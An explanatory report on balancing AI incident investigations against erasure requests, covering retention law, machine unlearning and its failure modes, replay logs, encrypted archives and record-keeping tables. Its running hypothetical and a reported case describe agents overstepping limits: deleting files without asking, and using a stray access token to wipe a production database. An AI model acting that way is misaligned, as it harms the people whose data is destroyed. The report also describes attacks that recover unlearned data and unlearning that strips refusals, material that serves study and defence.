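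The case is an imperfect model for an incident inquiry. A random sample can show how often ChatGPT reproduces articles, but investigators of an incident usually need one particular conversation. If a developer kept a random 20 million of 10 billion conversations, the chance of having kept that one would be 0.2%. The order also covered only output logs, so it didn't require OpenAI to keep the checkpoints that had produced them.

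### Deletion and incident reporting in the United States

California's deletion right comes closest to Europe's. The California Consumer Privacy Act lets residents ask a business to delete personal information it collected from them, and normally gives the business 45 days to respond. If the tenant lived in California, this right might not cover a complaint the developer received from the property firm.

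California's legislature has largely sided with the EDPB over Hamburg on whether model weights can be personal information. Since January 2025, the California Consumer Privacy Act has stated that personal information can exist in abstract digital formats, including AI systems capable of outputting it. Weights can therefore qualify, though not every set does. The Act also accommodates investigators more than the GDPR in one respect, because it has specific exceptions to deletion for information that a business reasonably needs to maintain security or to find and repair errors.

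Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include a loss of control that causes injury or death, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The report must briefly explain what happened, but the law does not require the developer to keep the checkpoint, the full logs or the training data behind the incident.

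The US Federal Trade Commission has sometimes required companies to delete entire models. In 2021 it made the photo app company Everalbum delete face-recognition models developed with users' photographs. Its 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid also covered models built from customers' images. These requirements are meant to stop companies from profiting from data they should not have used. But deleting every copy of a model would prevent anyone from testing it later, for example to find out whether it had wrongly identified a particular customer as a shoplifter.

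### Keeping everything in case of an incident

A developer might argue that the risk of a future incident justifies keeping all four stores indefinitely. This argument has some force because nobody knows in advance which conversation or update will matter, faults can go unnoticed for months, and injured people may have years to sue. Erasing data early could leave them unable to prove their case.

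To rely on legitimate interests under the EDPB's conditions, a developer must have an interest that is lawful, clearly defined, and "real and present", not speculative. An interest in finding the causes of incidents could meet these conditions at a large developer whose models have already caused some, but a vague wish to have the data in case it proves useful would not.

The next condition is harder to meet. Keeping the data must be necessary, meaning no less intrusive method would serve the purpose, and the amount kept must be proportionate. Software versions, settings and reward code contain little or no personal data, so developers can keep them for years without having to meet this condition. A complete archive of conversations is harder to justify, because almost none of them will ever be part of an incident. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, similarly argues in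 Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that minimising data includes not keeping it for longer than necessary.

Even necessary data has to pass a final balancing test, which considers people's reasonable expectations. Someone who deletes a chat after reading that it will disappear within 30 days doesn't expect the developer to keep it for ten years. A notice in the privacy policy wouldn't automatically change that, since the EDPB considers that telling people about a use isn't enough to make them expect it.

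European courts have considered a comparable argument about crime. An EU directive once made telecoms companies keep records of everyone's calls and messages, though not their content, for six months to two years in case the police needed them. The Court of Justice struck it down in 2014 because it interfered with the privacy of practically the whole population without limiting retention to what was strictly necessary. In later rulings, the court allowed more targeted retention and orders to freeze existing records quickly. Those cases concerned duties imposed by governments, so they don't directly settle what a company may choose to keep. But they make it unlikely that a court would accept the mere possibility of an incident as a reason to keep everyone's conversations forever.

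The developer's position changes once it learns of an incident. If the property firm reported its missing folder on 15 June, the developer would have a specific reason to keep the session log, the checkpoint that acted and the records of the 20 May update, even if some of them contained the tenant's complaint. If the firm didn't notice until August, the developer might already have deleted the log without breaking any law described here.

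## What unlearning removes and what it leaves

Deleting the tenant's complaint from a dataset does not change models already trained on it. Unlearning, the safeguard the EDPB mentions, means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. A developer facing both an erasure request and an open investigation would want to remove the complaint's influence and leave the rest of the model unchanged, but most methods remove only part of that influence and also change other behavior.

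### Exact and approximate unlearning

The natural standard is a model trained again from the beginning without the complaint. Two such retrainings would not give the same weights, because training involves chance, so the formal definition compares probabilities. Let *A* be the training procedure, *D* the full training data, *D*′ the same data without the complaint, and *U* the unlearning procedure. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, require the two routes to give identical distributions of models. For every set *T* of possible models,

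P(*U*(*A*(*D*)) ∈ *T*) = P(*A*(*D*′) ∈ *T*)

Exact unlearning means that training on everything and then unlearning the complaint is exactly as likely to produce any given kind of model as never training on the complaint.

Approximate unlearning allows a gap between the two. *Forgetting Any Data at Any Time* (2025) gives a common formal version, which limits the gap with two small numbers, ε and δ:

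P(*U*(*A*(*D*)) ∈ *T*) ≤ e^ε · P(*A*(*D*′) ∈ *T*) + δ

The same must hold with the two probabilities exchanged. Suppose ε is 0.1, δ is zero, and retraining would produce a given kind of model 10% of the time. Unlearning must then produce it between about 9% and 11% of the time. *Beyond Uniform Deletion* (2025) explains that a δ above zero lets unlikely outcomes break this limit. One simple way to meet the definition is to add enough random noise to the weights to hide the effect of any one record, but *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) warns that this often performs poorly.

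Most unlearning methods for language models come with no such guarantee, and researchers can only test whether they seem to have worked. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) puts many of them in a separate category, heuristic unlearning, which aims for a model that won't produce the unwanted content. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) says that such methods suppress outputs and arguably unlearn nothing.

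A model can still produce deleted information even after exact unlearning. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because people's own photographs include him. Similarly, a model retrained without the tenant's complaint could learn about the mould from her neighbours' complaints.

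### Retraining one shard at a time

Bourtoule and colleagues also proposed a method of exact unlearning that requires less computation, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). The developer divides the training data into *S* shards and trains a separate model on each in isolation. The system then combines the models' predictions by vote. Each record influences only the model for its own shard, so the developer has to retrain only that model after deleting the record.

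With 20 shards, one deletion means retraining 5% of the system. If the developer collects *K* requests and handles them together, the expected share of shards with at least one deleted record is

1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*K*

For 20 random requests, this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. For 60 requests it is about 95%, so sharding saves almost no retraining. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that the benefit of sharding disappears once there are about three times as many requests as shards.

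Slicing reduces retraining a little further. The developer trains each shard's model on its data in stages and saves a checkpoint before each stage, so retraining can start from the last checkpoint saved before the model trained on the record. The later stages take longest because they also repeat the earlier data, so slicing saves at most a third of the shard's retraining on average. With 20 shards and 50 slices, one deletion would require about 3.4% of the computation of a full training run instead of 5%.

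SISA reduces accuracy because each model is trained on only a fraction of the data. On records of shopping purchases, it handled eight deletions 4.63 times as fast as full retraining and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it handled 39 deletions only 1.36 times as fast, and the share of pictures whose correct label was among the system's top five guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points. Starting from a model pretrained on public data reduced such losses considerably.

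*Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that methods like this generally break down at the scale of modern language models. Every query would have to pass through all 20 models. The developer also has to choose SISA before training begins, so it can't help with an existing model. Continual updating adds another difficulty, because each update starts from weights shaped by all the earlier data. To delete a record exactly from an update in May, the developer of an ordinary model has to redo that update and every later one, which is the idea behind deletion by replay in *Unlearning at Scale* (2025).

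### How the approximate methods work

Approximate methods start from the finished model and train it a little more. The developer supplies a forget set, such as the tenant's complaint, and a retain set of material the model should still handle well.

The most direct approach reverses ordinary training. Where training normally lowers the model's loss on a text, gradient ascent raises it, so the text becomes less probable. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, describe the usual version, gradient difference, which minimises

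−*L*(forget) + *L*(retain)

The second term is meant to protect the model's other abilities. But the loss on the forget set can grow without limit as the probability of the text approaches zero, so the first term keeps changing the model for as long as training continues. Unrestrained ascent quickly ruins a model, according to *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026).

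Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the unwanted text as a response that a user has rejected, and eases off as the text becomes rarer. Let *r* be the probability that the model now gives the response, divided by the probability it gave before unlearning. The objective in *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) can then be rewritten for one response as

loss = (2/β) · log(1 + *r*^β)

β controls how fast the push fades. At the start, *r* is 1 and NPO pushes as hard as gradient ascent. If β is also 1, the push falls to 18% of its initial strength once the response is a tenth as likely as it was at the start, and to 2% once it is a hundredth as likely.

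During training, representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the model's activations on forget-set text towards a random direction at certain layers. As a result, later layers receive a scrambled signal whenever the unwanted subject comes up. On retain-set text, RMU keeps the activations close to those of the original model.

All three methods change the weights, but none measures whether the weights still hold the information. Gradient difference and NPO target the probability of an output, and RMU targets activations in a few layers. A model can meet any of these objectives by learning not to use information that remains in its weights.

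### Signs that the information is still there

Results from 2024 already suggested that this usually happens. Feng and colleagues describe a test by Łucki and colleagues of a model whose accuracy on questions about hazardous biology had fallen to 29.9% after RMU. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. Further training on five examples from the retain set raised accuracy to 62.4%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Deeb and Roger that reported recovery rates above 88% for leading methods.

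Lee and colleagues ran the clearest experiment, because they could compare their unlearned model with one that had never learned the information. They trained one small model on English and Korean text, and another, the oracle, on English only. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle until their outputs were almost indistinguishable. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean text, the bilingual model learned it far faster than the oracle did. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to imitate the same oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. So the bilingual model's advantage must have come from something left in its weights from its original training.

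A continually updated model can recover deleted knowledge without an attacker. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Change Is Damage*, point out that ordinary fine-tuning can bring the knowledge back even when the new data doesn't contain it. In a study they describe, a model had stopped producing the names of certain fictional authors, and training on similarly worded questions about other authors restored the names. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies syntax as a hidden cause of such failures. If the developer unlearned the tenant's complaint on Monday, training on other tenants' repair requests on Tuesday could therefore bring part of it back.

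Compression can have a similar effect. Developers often store weights less precisely to make a model cheaper to run. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) found that 4-bit storage generally left more memorised content than 8-bit storage. Rounding is a likely reason. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.34 and compression rounds both to 0.3, the change disappears.

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) reports that a model can often infer an unlearned fact from related knowledge it retains. If the model no longer states that the tenant has asthma but can still identify the inhaler she uses, her condition is little more private than before. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), Qian, Zhang and colleagues tested six unlearning methods on three models and found the methods vulnerable both to questions that draw on related knowledge and to light further training.

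Unlearned models can do well on standard scores and still reveal deleted information. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, tested NPO, two of its variants and RMU on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. Several unlearned models scored above 0.91 out of 1 for resembling a model that had never seen the forget set. Yet when another model wrote persistent, misleading prompts, the unlearned models revealed some of the deleted information in 72.8% to 84.3% of their responses, compared with 87.5% for the model before unlearning.

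These percentages are probably too high. The test covered only two authors and 40 questions. The researchers checked ten responses by hand and agreed with the automatic judge on seven. One of the eight kinds of prompt was multiple choice, where a model can pick the right answer without remembering it.

### When the test supplies the answer

The last problem is widespread. Feng and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. It then did significantly better on questions about other invented authors it had never encountered. The questions evidently share patterns that help a model guess, so if an unlearned model improves after the same training, the improvement may come from those patterns rather than from surviving memory.

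A prompt can also carry information. One earlier attack used an optimised string of 100 tokens to restore nearly 55% accuracy on about 1,300 biology questions. Feng and colleagues calculated that recording that many correct answers would take about 1,430 bits, and that a string of this length can hold about 1,500. To show that this can happen, they optimised a similar string on a model that had memorised the test, and the string raised the accuracy of that model's ordinary version from 39.9% to 53.8%.

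*Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines a still more powerful test. A soft token is a list of numbers that takes the place of a word in the model's input. Because an auditor can set the numbers freely, soft tokens can steer the model much more precisely than words can. The auditor chooses a target text and adjusts the soft tokens until the model writes it. If this takes only a few soft tokens, the auditor is meant to conclude that the model still contains the text.

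The researchers applied this test to models that had trained on TOFU, models that had unlearned it by seven different methods, and models that had never seen it. All of them needed about three soft tokens, with no significant difference. Ten soft tokens were enough to make a model output more than 400 random characters, which no training set could have contained, so a successful soft-token attack is not evidence that a model has retained anything from training.

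Every recovery test needs a control model that never saw the data. Lee and colleagues had one, so their evidence that information survives is stronger than the more dramatic percentages from other studies. A regulator who recovered the tenant's phone number from an unlearned model would have to show that the same method fails on a model trained without the number.

### Methods that hold up better

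Lee and colleagues used their finding about fresh weights to build a sturdier method. They first suppress the unwanted ability, then train a new model from random weights to imitate the suppressed one. The new model learns its teacher's behavior but mostly doesn't pick up the ability still hidden in the teacher's weights. A variant called UNDO uses less compute. It damages the old weights by mixing in random noise, then repairs them by the same kind of imitation. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted recovery as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the compute. That is still far too much compute for one tenant's request. These experiments removed broad abilities, such as Korean or multiplication, and removing a single record may work differently.

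Li and colleagues designed their method for models that keep changing. The method simulates a future update on a copy of the model and trains the original to keep the deleted knowledge suppressed after that update. They also checked that the model could still learn new tasks, because a model that learned poorly would also pass a recovery test. On average, the method reduced the recovery of deleted knowledge after ordinary fine-tuning by 9.9 percentage points, though it did not eliminate the risk, and raised accuracy on new tasks by 3.5 points.

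Unlearning methods that make removed knowledge harder to recover often weaken the model's general abilities too. *Rethinking Supervision Targets for Multimodal LLM Unlearning* (2026) compares methods on a model that handles both images and text. It reports that the method most resistant to recovery also reduced general capability, while the one that preserved the most capability was much easier to attack. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) suggests that robustness depends on which weights unlearning changes as well as how far it moves them.

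Tiwary and colleagues examine whether a developer can give the tenant evidence that it honoured her request. They compared eleven methods on TOFU by how well each forgot the data, kept other abilities, hid that a deletion had taken place, and allowed an audit. No method did well on all four. For the audit, the developer measures how much less probable each text has become since unlearning and checks whether the deleted texts stand out from the retained ones.

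The proposed remedy has two stages. First, further training makes the deleted text, on average, about 400 times less probable per token than before. This makes the audit easy but also makes the deletion easier for outsiders to detect. So second, when a user asks a question, the original model drafts the answer, and the system compares the probabilities that the original and unlearned models give it. If they differ too much, the system rejects the draft and tries again without the words that caused the difference.

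This arrangement brought auditing scores close to perfect on TOFU, but the data that was supposed to be deleted stays in the system. The original model still writes every answer, and the unlearned one serves only as a detector. The audit also needs the original model for comparison. Keeping the original would help an investigator, but the tenant had asked for the data to be removed. Tiwary and colleagues warn that the method would carry severe privacy risks for models with public weights, since the widened gap could help someone reconstruct the deleted text.

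### What unlearning does to an investigation

If the developer unlearns the complaint from the 14 June checkpoint and keeps only the result, the model that acted is gone, and rerunning the agent has the same weakness as testing a later version. Even exact unlearning guarantees only a model that retraining could plausibly have produced, but the investigators need the one that deleted the folder.

Unlearning can also change behaviour that seems unrelated to its target. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes using unlearning to stop two models from refusing requests about a single topic, such as cybersecurity. Refusals on some other topics fell too, and further training only partly restored them. Removing a safety habit is a drastic change, and removing one complaint about mould would probably have much smaller effects. But an investigator would still have to measure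 those effects, for instance by taking a copy of the original model, unlearning a random record from it in the same way, and comparing the result with the model that had unlearned the complaint.

Approximate unlearning methods can suppress a behaviour wherever it came from. So if the developer unlearned the suspect rollouts from the update of 20 May and the agent began asking first again, that would not prove that the rollouts had made it stop asking. In *Behavioral Couplings*, fine-tuning a model to show one behaviour also brought out another that nobody had trained. When the researchers applied NPO to the second behaviour beforehand, the same fine-tuning never produced it. An investigator who replayed that fine-tuning from the treated checkpoint would wrongly conclude that it was harmless.

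Retraining without the data is a better experiment, but Bogen and colleagues, writing about copyright, warn that the remaining data may contain other copies of the removed material.

Deletion from the current model also leaves older checkpoints untouched, and comparing one of them with the unlearned model may expose the deleted record. The complaint may remain in rollouts that quoted it, or in datasets that a model wrote after reading it. A smaller model trained on the old model's answers may also have learned it. The developer can find these copies only if it has recorded the lineage of each dataset and model. The records need dates because a smaller model trained on answers from before the unlearning needs checking, while one trained on later answers may not.

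### Whether suppression could satisfy the law

A reasonable defence of these imperfect methods is that the law may not always demand complete removal. Bogen and colleagues cite a 2019 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on requests to remove links from Google's search results. The court required Google to hide the links in its European versions, with measures that "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" access from a search on the person's name. It did not necessarily require deletion from the underlying storage. By analogy, a developer could leave the model's weights unchanged and add an output filter, software that blocks any answer containing the tenant's details.

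The analogy works best when the harm comes from what users see. If the tenant only worries that a stranger could get her phone number from the agent, a good filter is enough. The analogy works badly if she objects that the developer had no right to train on her complaint, because a filter does nothing about that use. The cases also differ because Google linked to pages that other people had published, while the developer put her complaint into its own training data.

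The EDPB's test for anonymity is a further obstacle because it covers both extracting a person's data directly from the weights and obtaining it through queries. A filter makes the second less likely but doesn't change the weights. Approximate unlearning might reduce both risks, but the developer would still have to show that they were insignificant, using tests that don't themselves supply the data being tested for, and repeat those tests after later updates and compression.

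A filter may also need the data it is supposed to protect, because the software has to recognise the tenant's phone number to block it. The developer could store a digest of the number instead, but there are only ten billion possible ten-digit numbers, so anyone who obtained an ordinary digest could try them all. Bogen and colleagues note the same tension between suppressing information and deleting it.

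For investigators, a filter is the least destructive of these options. It changes only the software around the model and leaves the model that acted intact, along with whatever it memorised. The developer would need to log when the filter was switched on and what it blocked, because during a rerun the filter could stop the agent from naming the file it had deleted.

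## Keeping evidence while honouring erasure requests

An output filter leaves the tenant's complaint in the weights, and unlearning alters the model that investigators need. Developers have better options if they organise their records before a request or an incident. They can store data so that one person's part can be deleted without affecting the rest, or keep something less revealing in its place.

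With any such design, the developer has to check whether the remaining data could still identify someone. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) propose three checks: whether anyone could isolate one person's record, link it to other data, or infer something about the person. Data that passes all three is anonymous, and data that fails one needs closer analysis. The answer can differ between holders, as the Court of Justice ruled for data with coded names. The EDPB issued the guidelines as a draft open for consultation until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

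### Replaying training without the deleted data

*Unlearning at Scale*, first released in August 2025 and later revised, describes the most exact design. The developer records how training ran, removes a person's examples from the stored data, and repeats the training. Everything else has to stay the same, so the software logs each microbatch, a small group of examples that the chip processes together.

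Each log entry is 32 bytes. Eight bytes hold the random seed, and eight hold a tag for checking which examples were in the group. The other 16 hold the learning rate (four bytes), the training step number (four), the group size (two), an end-of-step marker (two) and a checksum that reveals damage to the entry (four). The entry contains no training text. A separate manifest lists the identifier of every example in order. For the largest model in the experiments, the log and manifest together took up 4.1 MB, compared with 11.1 GB for one checkpoint.

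Suppose the tenant's complaint is example 4,817. The developer deletes its text, loads the last checkpoint from before the model first trained on it, and repeats the training from there. When the software reaches number 4,817 in the manifest, it inserts a dummy text with a weight of zero. The dummy has no effect on the model but keeps every later example in its original place. The training also has to add up the examples' losses instead of averaging them. With an average, removing one example out of four would change the divisor from four to three, which would give the other three more weight.

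The largest model was a 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, trained further on 20,256 examples. A replay with nothing deleted reproduced the original model exactly. After 1,013 randomly chosen examples were deleted, the replayed model matched a reference run in every parameter and optimizer value. The reference run gave those examples zero weight but still had their texts in its data store, so the match shows that the replay doesn't need the deleted texts. The match is weaker evidence that the software is free of errors, because both runs used largely the same code.

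These results come from narrow conditions. Every run used a single chip, with the same software and settings for the original and the replay. The developer must start logging before training begins, so the method doesn't work on a model trained without a log. The experiments briefly continued the training of finished models and handled one deletion request each. Gensyn's OPEN-1B suggests that exact replay on many chips is possible, though much slower than ordinary training.

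The experiments also did not cover reinforcement learning, where a model that has already trained on the complaint generates the later rollouts. Reusing those rollouts in a replay might pass on some of the complaint's influence.

### The cost of one early deletion

Replay saves little work unless the deleted data came late in training. Suppose *k* deletions fall at random places in a run. They divide it into *k* + 1 stretches of equal average length, so the earliest falls on average 1/(*k* + 1) of the way through. The developer has to replay everything after that point:

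expected share to replay ≈ *k*/(*k* + 1)

Even with a checkpoint just before the earliest deleted example, one deletion means replaying half the run on average, and nine mean replaying 90%. In the 2.8-billion-parameter test, the replay took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original training. When the deleted examples came late in a smaller model's run, the replay covered only 41% of the steps.

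Training on the same data several times increases how much of the run must be replayed to delete an example. An example used once in each of five passes first appears somewhere in the first fifth of the run, so deleting it would mean replaying about 90% of the run on average. Handling requests together reduces the computing needed: with a single pass through the data, nine separate replays would take about 4.5 times as much computing as the original run, while one replay for all nine requests would take 0.9 times as much.

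The manifest still contains the number 4,817 after the deletion. If that number is also the tenant's customer reference, it identifies her. *Unlearning at Scale* suggests replacing such identifiers with codes that depend on a secret key. Deleting one row from the replay data also leaves later checkpoints, backups and caches unchanged. But the checkpoint from before her complaint entered training can stay, provided no earlier data contained the complaint.

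### Encrypted archives with expiry dates

A developer could instead encrypt its archive, give a few people access, and set a date on which each record expires. To erase a record, it destroys that record's key. This works quickly even when copies exist in many places. By contrast, Google Cloud allows up to 180 days to erase every copy of a customer's data, as Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri (2026) note in *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten*.

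Encryption alone doesn't amount to erasure. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) treat encrypted personal data as personal data. Deleting the key makes the data unintelligible only if nobody has already copied the key, and only until someone breaks the encryption. The guidelines address blockchains, where deleting an entry is often impracticable. A developer with an ordinary archive can and should delete the encrypted file as well as the key, because otherwise someone could steal a copy and keep it until decryption methods improve.

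The arrangement of keys also matters. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a tamper-evident log for AI agents that derives each event's key from a key shared across a whole period. If the developer deletes one event's key, anyone with the shared key can calculate it again. If the developer destroys the shared key, it loses every other session from that period too, including any that investigators need. Giving each person a separate random key avoids this, but the developer then needs an index of which records concern whom. That index is itself personal data, but going without one is risky. Clearview AI, which trained a face-recognition system on billions of photographs, couldn't find all the pictures of a given person when people asked for erasure, and Sun and colleagues report that several regulators fined it in 2022.

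Using a separate encryption key for each tenant works for logs and rollouts but not for weights, because nobody can encrypt just one tenant's share of a checkpoint. The developer has to keep or delete the whole checkpoint.

Rules against tampering can conflict with erasure requests. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), US broker-dealers that keep electronic records must either use storage that nobody can overwrite or keep an audit trail from which they can recreate a deleted record. An archive with that kind of audit trail would allow anything the developer had erased to be recreated. Storage that nobody can overwrite is easier to reconcile with erasure if each record is encrypted with its own key, because the developer can delete the key and leave the encrypted text in place. The survey adds that these rules don't settle whether an agent's prompts and reasoning count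 as records.

*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recommends tying expiry dates to the deadlines for making claims. It also recommends limiting the archive to what a reconstruction needs, storing the keys to people's identities separately, and documenting the legal basis when designing the system. This is sensible, but claim deadlines can run to years, which is too long to keep most conversations when nothing has gone wrong yet.

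### Hashes and manifests without the content

A developer could keep only a hash of each record, along with a manifest of versions, datasets and settings. A hash can show that nobody has altered a surviving copy of a transcript, but it can't recover a lost one.

A digest, or hash, can still be personal data, because anyone with a copy of the tenant's complaint could compute an ordinary hash of it and look for a match. The EDPB considers ordinary hashes generally inadequate for a public blockchain. A hash made with a secret key or a long random value is safer, but it still counts as personal data. Once the developer deletes that key or value, nobody should be able to link the hash to the original.

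The developer can go further by using a cryptographic commitment, computed from the record and a secret random value. Revealing both later can prove what the record contained. With the right kind of commitment, once both are deleted, nobody can use the commitment to recover the record or even recognise it. Investigators would see that the entry is unreadable, but the commitment can still help them check that nobody has changed the entries around it.

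### Gradient sketches in place of examples

Traceprop's compressed gradients, or sketches, could let a developer delete rollouts and still estimate which ones shaped a behaviour. In one configuration, Nautiyal stores 2 KB per example, or 200 MB for 100,000 rollouts. Each sketch is linked to the row of the source file it came from. Once the rollouts were deleted, though, investigators might learn that row 4,817 ranked first but be unable to read it. They could still use the sketches to compare groups of rollouts, such as tidying jobs and email tasks, if the source files had informative labels.

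It is unclear how much of the original text a sketch reveals. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed training text from the gradients of modern language models. Its reconstructions scored more than 70% on a measure of word overlap with the original, even with some random noise added to the gradients. It used uncompressed gradients, though, which contain far more information than a 2 KB sketch.

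Studies disagree about how well compressing gradients prevents data from being reconstructed from them. *Trustworthiness of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Distributed Learning* (2024) gives theoretical reasons why two kinds of compression hinder reconstruction. In *Intrinisic Gradient Compression for Federated Learning* (2021), a picture recovered from compressed gradients looked much less like the original but still revealed some information. *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning* (2022) used a different attack and recovered visual details even from heavily compressed gradients. The last two studies used images, and none of the three tested Traceprop's sketches. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that reconstruction is less worrying because an attacker without the original data can't easily tell whether the result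 is correct.

Someone recognising the tenant's complaint from its sketch is probably a greater risk than someone reconstructing it. Anyone with the complaint, the checkpoint and the compression settings could compute a sketch and look for a close match in the archive. The developer should therefore treat the archived sketch as personal data and delete it with the example. Traceprop's sample erasure report still lists the erased row numbers, which need the same care as the identifiers in a replay manifest.

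### Custody by an independent body

An independent custodian could hold copies of logs, digests or checkpoints and release them only after an incident. Investigators would then have a second set of records, which the developer couldn't alter, to compare with the developer's own. The message board allowed a similar comparison in the Hugging Face inquiry.

Moving data to a custodian doesn't make it anonymous. Under the EDPB's draft, a body that processes data on a developer's behalf must treat the data as personal if it is personal for the developer, but a body that decides for itself how and why to use the data can judge from its own position whether it is personal. The draft's example is a research institute that receives patient records from a hospital and has no means of identifying the patients.

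An incident archive would rarely qualify as anonymous, because its logs contain readable names and it supplies investigators who may well be able to identify people. If the custodian is likely to pass the data to someone who could identify people, the data counts as personal for the custodian too. A contract that forbids identification helps, but the draft doesn't treat it as equal to a legal prohibition. The tenant's erasure request would therefore have to reach the custodian as well as the developer.

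A better arrangement might split control, with the developer storing the encrypted archive and the custodian holding the keys. Neither could then read the archive alone, and the custodian could destroy the tenant's key on request. The developer could still delete the files, so the custodian would also need its own copy of anything it wanted to protect.

### A request on day 30 and an incident on day 45

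Suppose the property firm's case had happened on different dates. On day 0, one of the developer's daily updates trains the agent to delete files without asking. One of the update's 100,000 rollouts quotes the tenant's complaint. On day 30, the tenant asks the developer to erase her data, and the developer has no ground to refuse because nobody expects a legal claim. On day 45, the agent deletes the folder.

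The table shows what investigators could still find out if the developer had relied on one design alone.

| Design | Version and input | Update | Data or rewards | Consideration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay without the complaint | Version only, unless the developer also logs sessions | Yes, by testing recomputed checkpoints | Yes, by replaying with other changes | Only with a session log |
| Encrypted archive, 90-day expiry, her rollout erased | Yes | Yes, if the old checkpoints can stay | Mostly, but no exact replay of the original update | Yes |
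| Encrypted archive, 30-day expiry | Yes | No, only that the habit existed by day 15 | No | Yes |
| Digests and manifests | Identifies the version and can verify someone else's transcript | Lists the changes, but can't test them | Lists the datasets and reward versions, but can't test them | No |
| Gradient sketches | No | No | Suggests groups of examples, if a suitable checkpoint survives | No |
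| Independent custody | Depends on what the custodian holds | Same | Same | Same |

The erasure has little effect on how well investigators can answer the first and last questions, because the session on day 45 came after it and they need only that day's log and checkpoint. The records from day 0 are the ones at risk, and a 30-day expiry would have destroyed them even if the tenant had never requested erasure.

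In the first row, the developer retrains without the complaint and deploys the new model before day 45. The model that deletes the folder is therefore descended from the replayed checkpoints, so those are the ones to search. Removing one rollout in 100,000 would probably leave the habit in place, and the search should lead to the replayed version of the day 0 update.

Investigators would be much worse off if the agent had deleted the folder on day 20 and nobody had noticed until day 45. The model that acted would then belong to the original line, which cannot be replayed exactly without the complaint that the developer erased on day 30. Replay could produce only a close approximation of that model, so investigators could test the real one only if the developer had kept its checkpoint.

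### What to keep and for how long

Several of these designs can be combined, and no single one is enough. A developer could keep session logs encrypted under separate keys, every deployed checkpoint for a limited time, and a replay log that allows it to remove individual examples. It could give digests of all of these to a custodian on the day it creates them.

Leung and colleagues argue that most insurance claims require only a fixed record of the version, settings, context, tool calls and results, not the model checkpoint. They discuss a reported incident from April 2026, in which a coding agent at the software company PocketOS found an access token meant for other work and used it to delete a production database and its backups. A record of the agent's instructions, the token's permissions and the command would show how the access controls failed, but investigators would probably need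 the model to find out why the agent looked for a token instead of stopping.

The AI Act's retention periods don't cover checkpoints, as *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) also points out. Six months seems a reasonable time to keep deployed checkpoints. OpenAI began investigating the goblins in November 2025 and was still making corrections in March 2026, so one or two months would have been too short. For the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, six months of daily weights and weekly training states would take up about 51 TB.

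In the table below, L marks entries based on law or a regulator's guidance, E marks entries based on published measurements or experiments, and J marks judgements. The sizes assume the same model, sessions of 200,000 tokens, and updates with 100,000 rollouts of 20,000 tokens each, at four bytes per token. The second column is based on the investigations and experiments in earlier sections (E).

| Record | Question it helps answer | Approximate size | Personal data | Possible retention | On an erasure request |
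|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session log with full context, tool calls and output | Version and input; consideration | 0.8 MB per session (J) | Yes, as readable text (L) | At least six months for high-risk systems from December 2027 (L); otherwise 90 days (J) | Delete it, unless a legal duty or claim requires it (L) |
| Software versions, settings, system prompts and reward code | Version and input; data or rewards | A few MB per update (J) | Little or none (J) | Ten years for high-risk systems' documentation (L); the same for the rest (J) | Usually nothing to delete (J) |
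| Weights of each deployed checkpoint | Version and input; update; consideration | 140 GB (E) | Sometimes, as memorised text (E); legal status varies by case (L) | Six months (J) | Test for the person's data; delete the checkpoint if it can be extracted (J) |
| Weekly full training state | Update; data or rewards | 980 GB (E) | As for weights (E, L) | Six months (J) | Keep states from before the data entered training; treat later ones like weights (J) |
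| Training examples and rollouts with rewards | Data or rewards | 8 GB per update (J) | Yes, as readable text (L) | Six months (J), if the purpose still requires them (L) | Delete the person's examples (L); use dummies in replay (E) |
| Replay log and manifest | Update; data or rewards | 20 MB per update, with one rollout per microbatch (E) | Yes, if identifiers can be linked to people (L) | As long as the training states (J) | Destroy the key behind the person's coded marker (J) |
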